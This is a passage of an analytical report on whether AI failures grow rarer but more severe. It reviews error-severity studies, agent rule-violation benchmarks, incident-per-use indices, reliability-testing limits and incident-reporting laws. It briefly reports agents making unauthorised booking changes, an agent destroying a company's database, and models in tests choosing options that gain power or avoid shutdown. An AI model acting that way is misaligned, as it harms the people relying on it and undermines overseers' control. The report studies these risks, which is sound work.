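In the paper's main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both have an error rate of 0.586, but their slopes are 0.655 and 1.122. Each extra point of severity therefore makes errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. Two extra points make errors about 20 times rarer for DeepSeek and 175 times rarer for Ministral.

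How much this matters depends on how much harm each additional point adds, which nobody has measured. If each point meant ten times as much harm, the slope would equal the tail exponent, and DeepSeek's value of 0.655 would be alarming. If each point meant about three times as much harm, the exponents would be roughly 1.3 and 2.2, and average harm would be finite in both cases.

However, the two slopes cover different ranges of errors. For each model, Wang uses the cutoff above which a straight line fits best. In the full results, DeepSeek's fit starts with the mildest errors, at 0.5, and Ministral's starts at 2.5. The paper's error counts allow a comparison from the same starting point.

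| Errors included | Slope for DeepSeek-V3.2 | Slope for Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | about 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 and above | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 and above | 0.93 | 1.12 |

Most of the gap disappears. The gap that remains in the last row is about as large as its standard error, because it is based on 44 errors by DeepSeek and 73 by Ministral. At 3 and above, the two models made the same number of errors, 17 each in about 4,000 questions. The example therefore does not show that one model's mistakes are worse than the other's.

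The broader claim, that models with the same error rate can differ in severity, has better support. Wang also compared the number of severe errors (those scored 3 or higher) without fitting a slope, and found significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates. For example, Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3-Next both erred on about 59% of questions, but Mistral made about 7,600 severe errors per million questions and Qwen about 3,300. The absolute numbers are probably too high, because in a small pilot a human expert agreed with fewer than one in five of the AI judges' scores of 2.5 or more.

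Wang also tested whether a model's mild errors on easy questions could predict its severe errors on hard ones. If they could, a company could try a model on simple work and extrapolate to harder work. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. Harder questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and the increase could not be predicted from the easy questions.

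### Whether larger models make worse mistakes

If larger models made fewer but worse mistakes, automation's pattern would appear within the models themselves. Wang reports something close to this for dense models, which use all their parameters for every answer. Larger ones tended to have smaller slopes, and so heavier upper tails. The rank correlation between size and slope was −0.56 with AI judges and −0.86 with human judges.

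This finding is fragile. Once Wang removes the effect of the error rate, the correlation with AI scores shrinks to −0.20, which could easily be chance. If the fit starts at 1.5 for every model, the correlation becomes +0.84. Wang argues that both the negative and the positive correlation are real, because larger models make fewer small slips but a higher share of their errors are severe fabrications.

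The human ratings are less independent than they look. The three experts agreed well, but they rated only 519 answers, about 35 per model. Wang also selected the answers to cover five bands of severity, so the sample alone does not show how often each level occurs.

For this report, the average severity of an error matters more than the slope of the upper tail. Wang's results give this average, because a slope b fitted to scores of 0.5 and above depends only on the average score (average = 0.25 + 0.434 ÷ b).

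| Dense model | Error rate | Average score of an error | Errors of 3 or more per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.45 | 1.7 | 52,900 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.39 | 2.0 | 62,700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1.0 | 9,800 |
| Ministral-14B | 0.59 | 1.1 | 4,300 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.63 | 1.0 | 5,800 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.57 | 1.0 | 6,000 |

The smallest models appear to make fewer but much worse errors, which is the opposite of the claim about size. A model with four billion parameters is unlikely to know more facts than one with 27 billion, so the scoring probably explains the result. The second AI judge often failed to return a score for small models' answers. With two judges, an answer counts as flawed if either marks it down, and averaging their scores makes the error look milder. Answers scored by only one judge would therefore seem to contain fewer but worse errors.

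The average score hardly changes with size from eight billion parameters upwards. This is weak evidence against the idea that larger models make worse mistakes, and it covers only a modest range, since the largest dense model had 36 billion parameters. Wang tested no proprietary frontier models and excluded reasoning models because a length limit cut off their answers.

Wang also finds that severe errors are more often fabrications, while mild ones are mostly facts recalled wrongly. This is partly because only fabrications can receive the scale's top two scores. More importantly, the scale rates statements, not their consequences. An invented court case scores 4 whether a student glances at it or a lawyer cites it in court. The study is a preprint by a single author, and an AI wrote the questions, including some meant to elicit fabrications.

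### How badly agents break the rules

An agent's errors can lead more directly to harm because the agent acts on them. In the τ-bench tests described earlier, Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o check each agent's full record for broken rules. An airline agent might break one by refunding the wrong amount, changing a booking without permission, skipping an identity check or giving in to a customer who demanded an exception.

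The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and each company's most capable models did best. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and serious ones were rare. If more capable models always had a larger share of severe failures, one might expect to see that here, so the result favours the optimists.

The method could easily have missed a heavy tail, though. The safety score follows the same logic as harm per use:

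safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

Severity takes only three values: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that makes a low-severity violation in 10% of runs therefore gets the same score as one that makes a high-severity violation in 2.5% of them. The scale treats the worst possible action as only four times as bad as a trivial one. For PocketOS's founder, losing his database was surely far more than four times as bad as a wrong refund would have been.

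The labels are also lenient. The judge's instructions describe scores of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, with exposed personal data and damaged records as examples. But the team counted scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium when calculating the metric, so some violations labeled medium may be ones the judge was told to consider high severity.

Each agent did 26 tasks five times under normal conditions, for a total of 130 runs. Even if an agent committed no grave violation in 130 independent runs, its true rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. A simulated airline desk also limits what can go wrong, since the agent can only mishandle bookings, payments and customer data.

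Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. In their results, newer agents break rules less often in ordinary customer service, and there is no sign that the violations have become worse, but the results cannot show how bad the worst violation in 10,000 would be.

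### Incidents per use

For deployed AI, the equivalent of aviation's accident rate would be incidents per unit of usage. Trout and colleagues built a rough version of this measure for 2023 to 2025. They combined several data series into an index of incidents and several others into an index of usage, setting each series to 1 in its first year, usually 2023.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 1 | 3.8 |
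| Usage index | 1 | 19.3 |
| Incidents per use | 1 | 0.2 |

Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year. Over two years, incidents per use therefore fell by about 80%, even though the number of incidents nearly quadrupled.

The result does not depend on any single source. When the team left out one data series at a time, incidents per use in 2025 ranged from 11% to 31% of the 2023 level. When it left out two at a time, incidents per use fell in 35 of 36 cases. The exception left out both media reports and lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own disclosures, which barely cover 2023.

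It is much less certain that the index measures failures. It combines lawsuits, incidents reported in the media, and disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The disclosures include banned accounts, removed content and reports of child abuse material, so they mostly concern misuse by people and often count harm the company prevented. Some of the lawsuits are over the data developers used to train their models and have little to do with whether the models work.

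Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, which makes the improvement look smaller than it is. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may report fewer of its mistakes, and companies have reason to keep quiet about their own, both of which make the improvement look larger. Usage is also hard to measure, because reasoning models generate far more text to answer the same question, so counting that text exaggerates the growth in AI use.

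The improvement is smaller in the best-matched data, which cover only OpenAI. Trout and colleagues compared the company's moderation actions with messages sent to ChatGPT. From 2024 to 2025, actions grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by only about 12%. The true improvement could be larger if OpenAI also got better at detecting violations. But much of the steep fall in the combined index comes from comparing unrelated series, such as media reports, which roughly doubled, and business spending on AI models, which grew 25-fold.

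Pan and colleagues treat this kind of evidence more strictly, using descriptions of incidents to classify causes but not to calculate rates. They point out that records of AI failures rarely include how much people used the system. Trout and colleagues describe their own result as directional and note that three yearly figures cannot establish a statistical trend. Incidents per use have probably fallen, but the size of the fall is a rough guess.

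### Whether the largest losses are growing

But Trout and colleagues also warn that the worst losses are growing. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company, was suing Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also point to a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits, which could each settle for millions.

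Part of such a rise would happen even if no individual failure became more dangerous, because the largest of many incidents tends to be larger than the largest of a few. In a group of n losses, the biggest is typically close to the size that only one loss in n exceeds. For a power law, that size is

x₀ × n^(1/α)

Four times as many incidents therefore multiply the typical maximum by 4^(1/α).

| Tail exponent | How much rarer a loss ten times as large is | Growth in the largest loss with four times as many incidents |
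|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 4 times |
| 0.74 (the cyber-insurance estimate) | 5.5 times | 6.5 times |

With an exponent of 1.5, the record loss would be about 2.5 times as large in 2025 as in 2023, even though the chance that an incident is severe stayed the same. If incidents doubled every year from 2022 to 2026, there would be 16 times as many, and the record loss would be about six times as large with an exponent of 1.5 and about 42 times as large with an exponent of 0.74.

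The losses in the report's cases differ by far more than that. The Air Canada dispute was over a few hundred dollars, so a loss of tens of millions is tens of thousands of times larger. Growth in the number of incidents cannot explain a difference that large.

But these cases are not known to be the largest losses of their years. The Air Canada case became famous because a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's words, not because of the money involved. The customer also used the chatbot shortly before ChatGPT was released, so it may not have been general-purpose AI. Comparing a well-known small case with a large legal claim is weak evidence of how the distribution of losses has changed. The amount claimed in a lawsuit may also be far more than a court awards.

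The warning could still be right. People now give agents much wider permissions than chatbots had in 2022. Trout and colleagues also cite Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws when their safeguards are off. The examples suggest that the potential for harm has grown, which is a good reason to expect larger losses in future, but they are weaker evidence that the average failure has already become worse.

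### Which outcomes the data can exclude

Incidents per use have fallen since 2023. If the rate is now about a fifth of what it was then, harm per use is lower today unless the average incident has become more than about five times as harmful (1 ÷ 0.196 = 5.1). Leaving out one data series at a time moves this threshold to between three and nine times.

This threshold separates a partial escape from a worsening. The index counts incidents but does not record how much harm each one caused, so it cannot rule out a partial escape, a full escape or a worsening.

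When losses have a heavy tail, a single one can cause a fivefold rise in the average, so even a rise that large can be missed. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents in 2023 and 3,770 in 2025, with an average cost of $1,000 in both years. That would be a full escape. One additional loss of about $15.5 million in 2025 would raise the average more than fivefold and change the result to a worsening. Wolf River's claim alone is of that order, and a confidential settlement of the same size might never appear in any public record.

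The studies of models do not settle the question either. Rabanser and colleagues' results are consistent with a full escape from the pattern in routine customer service, where violations became rarer and mostly stayed mild. Wang's data show no clear rise in average severity among models with eight billion parameters or more. Both studies are fair evidence that ordinary mistakes are not getting worse, but they grade errors on short, bounded scales, so neither could detect a rare failure thousands of times worse than the rest.

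All of these comparisons are also between AI systems. Automation's pattern is about what happens when machines replace people, but neither study gave people the same tasks and graded their errors on the same scale. Even if AI does less harm per use today than in 2023, it might do more or less harm than the workers it replaces.

Total harm per year is somewhat easier to judge. With nearly four times as many incidents, it has fallen only if the average incident has become more than about 73% less harmful, and there is no evidence in the data of so large a drop. If the incident index is even roughly right, total harm has probably risen, though so have the benefits of using AI.

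In anaesthesia, better records give strong evidence that the remaining failures did not cause worse injuries. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. American insurers and anaesthetists also pooled their malpractice claims, and the share that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Severe injuries thus became rarer both per patient and as a share of claims, so the remaining failures were milder by this measure. However, the average payment per successful claim rose over the same period.

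## Observations that would decide the question

Anaesthetists' insurers recorded the injury behind each claim for decades, so anaesthetists can say that severe injuries became rarer. Six measurements would allow a similar judgement about general-purpose AI. In the table, escape from automation's pattern can be full or partial.

| Observation | Escape predicts | Worsening predicts | Existing data |
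|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity of a failure across model generations, with permissions held fixed | Level or falling, or rising more slowly than failures fall | Rising faster than failures fall | Benchmarks with coarse severity scales |
| Share of failures that the system flags before they do harm | Rising, or falling more slowly than failures do | Falling so fast that unflagged failures become more common | Confidence scores on benchmarks |
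| Exceptions that agents resolve or make worse, against matched human teams | Agents cause less total damage | Agents resolve more but make a few far worse | Many tests of agents, and a human comparison for database repairs |
| Success of a persistent attacker with a fixed budget | Falling, even when attackers use the newest models | Steady, or recovering as attackers improve | Results for recent models |
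| Overlap of errors between models as they improve | Level or falling | Rising, especially for severe errors | Multiple-choice tests |
| Total loss per use, including the largest losses | Below what people would have caused | Above what people would have caused | Rough incident counts without loss totals |

The last measurement, total loss per use, comes closest to settling the question because it distinguishes escaping the pattern from making it worse. It also takes the longest, since one enormous loss can outweigh years of good results. The other five would give earlier evidence and show where the harm comes from.

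### Why permissions have to stay fixed

Suppose a company's average agent failure cost $100 last year and costs $400 this year. The company has switched to a newer model, but it has also let the agent make payments. To find out which change is responsible, it can test both models with both sets of permissions on copies of its systems. These are hypothetical results:

| Average cost of a failure | Without payment access | With payment access |
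|---|---|---|
| Older model | $100 | $450 |
| Newer model | $90 | $400 |

Here the newer model's failures cost slightly less than the older model's, both with and without payment access, so the whole increase comes from delegation. If the newer model's failures had cost $380 without payment access, the model itself would be the main cause. Last year's and this year's averages alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

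The tasks have to stay the same too, because people give harder work to a model they trust. Even then, the average cost per failure can rise simply because the newer model has stopped making cheap mistakes. The company should also count how many failures per million tasks cost more than a set amount, such as $10,000. If that number falls while the average rises, the model has become safer.

Because companies rarely change one thing at a time, Srivastava and Sah suggest using rules that require human review above a certain threshold. If a shop's staff must approve every refund over $1,000, refunds of $990 and $1,010 are nearly alike except for the approval, so a difference in losses between them is mostly due to supervision. Srivastava and Sah estimate that an incident study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, to reliably detect a threefold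 difference.

Holding permissions fixed isolates the model's effect, but it excludes any losses that occur because people delegate more to better models. Those losses still matter to society, so the last row of the table includes them. If total loss per use rises while severity under fixed permissions does not, narrowing the model's access is a more promising remedy than improving the model.

### Fair comparisons for the other measurements

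The share of failures that a system flags can be misleading on its own. Suppose an older agent fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks and flags 60 of those failures, while a newer one fails on 10 and flags 3. The flagged share drops from 60% to 30%, but the number of unflagged failures also drops, from 40 to 7. A fair test would report unflagged failures per 1,000 tasks. It would also report false alarms, because an agent that flagged every task would have no unflagged failures.

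To compare agents with people, researchers could plant the same faults in identical copies of a system and assign each copy at random to an agent or a human team. They would record how much damage users suffered and compare it with the damage in a copy where nobody intervened. They could also include two kinds of human team, one that handles faults every week and one that has spent six months supervising an agent. The difference between the two kinds of team would measure the skill decay that Bainbridge described. Letting the agents hand over some faults to each team would show how much that decay matters in practice.

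Researchers should measure an attacker's budget in money rather than attempts, because attempts become cheaper as models improve. The most useful result would be the average cost of a successful attack, which people could compare with what the attack is worth. General-purpose AI would escape the pattern only if the cost of an attack grew at least as fast as the value that people entrust to agents.

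Studies of errors shared across models have mostly counted all wrong answers equally, but overlap in harmless mistakes would matter much less for severity than overlap in damaging ones. Researchers would need to know whether different models take the same damaging actions, such as deleting the same kind of file in the same situation.

### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

It would be convenient if developers could settle all this before release by testing each agent thoroughly. They can show that common failures have become rare, but the number of trials they need grows quickly as the failure rate falls. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

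(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. The table applies this to an agent that takes an hour per task.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time with 1,000 copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
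| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 340 years |

If one failure occurs, the developer needs more trials, about 4.7 million in total, to rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

The standard in the last row matches the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues note. Airliners made 35.2 million flights in 2025. Even if each flight lasted two and a half hours, the world's fleet would need 34 years to log three billion hours.

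NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explained the problem for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

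Engineers can use a shortcut called a reliability growth model, in which they test a program, fix each bug they find, and plot how the failure rate falls. For one program in an experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. So even if the trend is right, nobody can test the program for long enough to confirm it.

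In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also considered evidence other than testing, including models of a system's structure and a record of good engineering practice. Combining these sources can justify a stronger claim than testing alone, but not a claim of ultrahigh dependability.

Developers can test general-purpose AI on a larger scale than the systems in those papers. Butler and Finelli assumed that few companies could afford to test more than ten copies, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model. At a dollar a trial, three million trials would cost $3 million, which a large developer can afford. But someone still has to judge whether each result is correct, and that may cost far more than running the agent. An automatic judge is cheaper, but it would have to miss almost none of the severe failures.

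The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three million attempts at the same 26 airline tasks would reveal very little about anything else. Each new model also needs fresh trials. Developers release models every few months, so a developer could complete the test in the second row of the table just as it releases its next model.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The 3/n rule treats every trial as a pass or fail. With a language model, a developer can also ask the same question many times and estimate how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such estimates to predict failures that have not yet appeared. Most of the team works at Anthropic.

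The method begins with one kind of bad behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. It then has four steps:

1. Collect 100 to 1,000 queries of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. The researchers can compute this from the model's own word probabilities, or sample many responses and count.
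3. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each to a score, −log(−log p). Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that matters in real use. For a million queries, that share is one in a million. Convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, which produces a straight line on this scale. In terms of the original probabilities, if Q(n) is the level that only one query in n reaches, then

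−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c are constants that come from the fitted line. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one query in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the formula shrinks it by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Likely highest elicitation probability | Basis |
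|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. The forecast would still be that a million queries probably include one that causes a failure about once in 15 attempts.

The same probabilities can also predict whether the behaviour will appear at all. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous.

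The forecasts were checked against many more queries than had been used to fit them. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the misuse tests of this kind, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. But some misses were very large, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50.

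The team also forecast whether models would choose options that gave them more power or kept them from being shut down, depending on the role a developer had assigned them. These forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when none of the tested roles had made the model more likely than not to choose such an option. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently in a real task.

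The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the tests, for example from 100 queries to 100,000. Deployed models answer billions of queries a day, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect that the line could extend that far, but Butler and Finelli's example is a reason for caution, because a trend that fits well in testing may not hold far beyond it. AI developers are better placed to check, however, because they can compare the forecast with what happens as queries accumulate. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during use.

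The method's more serious limitation is its assumption that future queries will resemble the tested ones. An attacker who studies the model and adapts will break this assumption, and the researchers tested only attackers who do not adapt. Ordinary users can break it too, by giving a better model tasks that nobody would have given its predecessor. Researchers must also define the bad behaviour in advance, so the method cannot forecast a kind of failure nobody has thought of. It predicts how often a behaviour will occur, but not how much harm it will do.

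### What incident reports will record

Real use includes the adaptive attackers and unforeseen tasks that tests leave out, and it supplies far more trials than any laboratory. AI systems that handle billions of queries a day can reach three billion uses within days, while airliners take decades to log as many flight hours. But it is hard to learn which uses ended in harm and how severe that harm was.

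Laws will provide some of this information. Trout and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but that much of the data will be available only to regulators. The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

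California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, generally gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and will give developers 72 hours.

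These laws focus on the most extreme harm. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. PocketOS's lost database would fall far below that threshold. Reports under these laws could eventually show whether disasters are becoming more common, but not how severe the average failure is, because they leave out nearly all less extreme failures.

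Trout and colleagues propose two data sources that would cover more ordinary failures. Insurers would build a shared database that combines public reports with their customers' private records, including the type of system, kind of harm, estimated loss and root cause. Major cyber insurers formed a similar partnership, CyberAcuView, in 2021. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology would also run a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets aviation workers report mistakes and near misses in confidence.

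Both proposals face an incentive problem. Insurers often keep claims data to themselves because it helps them set better prices than their rivals. Trout and colleagues argue that this advantage will fade quickly for AI, since the data go out of date within months. They are less hopeful that developers will volunteer reports of near misses that could damage their reputations, and they cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. They therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents as well.

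Even complete reports wouldn't show how often AI is used, so the failure rate would remain unknown. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI, so that premiums can depend on usage. If insurers added those figures to the shared database, researchers could calculate losses per use.

The reports should also state what the agent had permission to do and who was supervising it. Srivastava and Sah note that most AI incident databases do not record the level of automation. Without that field, nobody could use the reports to tell whether failures came from a worse model or from wider delegation. The reports should include failures that people caught in time, because otherwise good supervision will make a company's model look better than it is.

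Silent failures are the hardest to count because unnoticed errors go unreported. Trout and colleagues recommend software that watches agents for unusual behaviour, but a plausible wrong answer may not look unusual, so random audits would help. If a firm had experts recheck 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and they found no harmful errors, the 3/n rule would put the rate at no more than about one in 1,000. If 1,000 firms did the same and pooled their results, the limit on their average rate would be about one in a million, provided the experts could recognise harmful errors.
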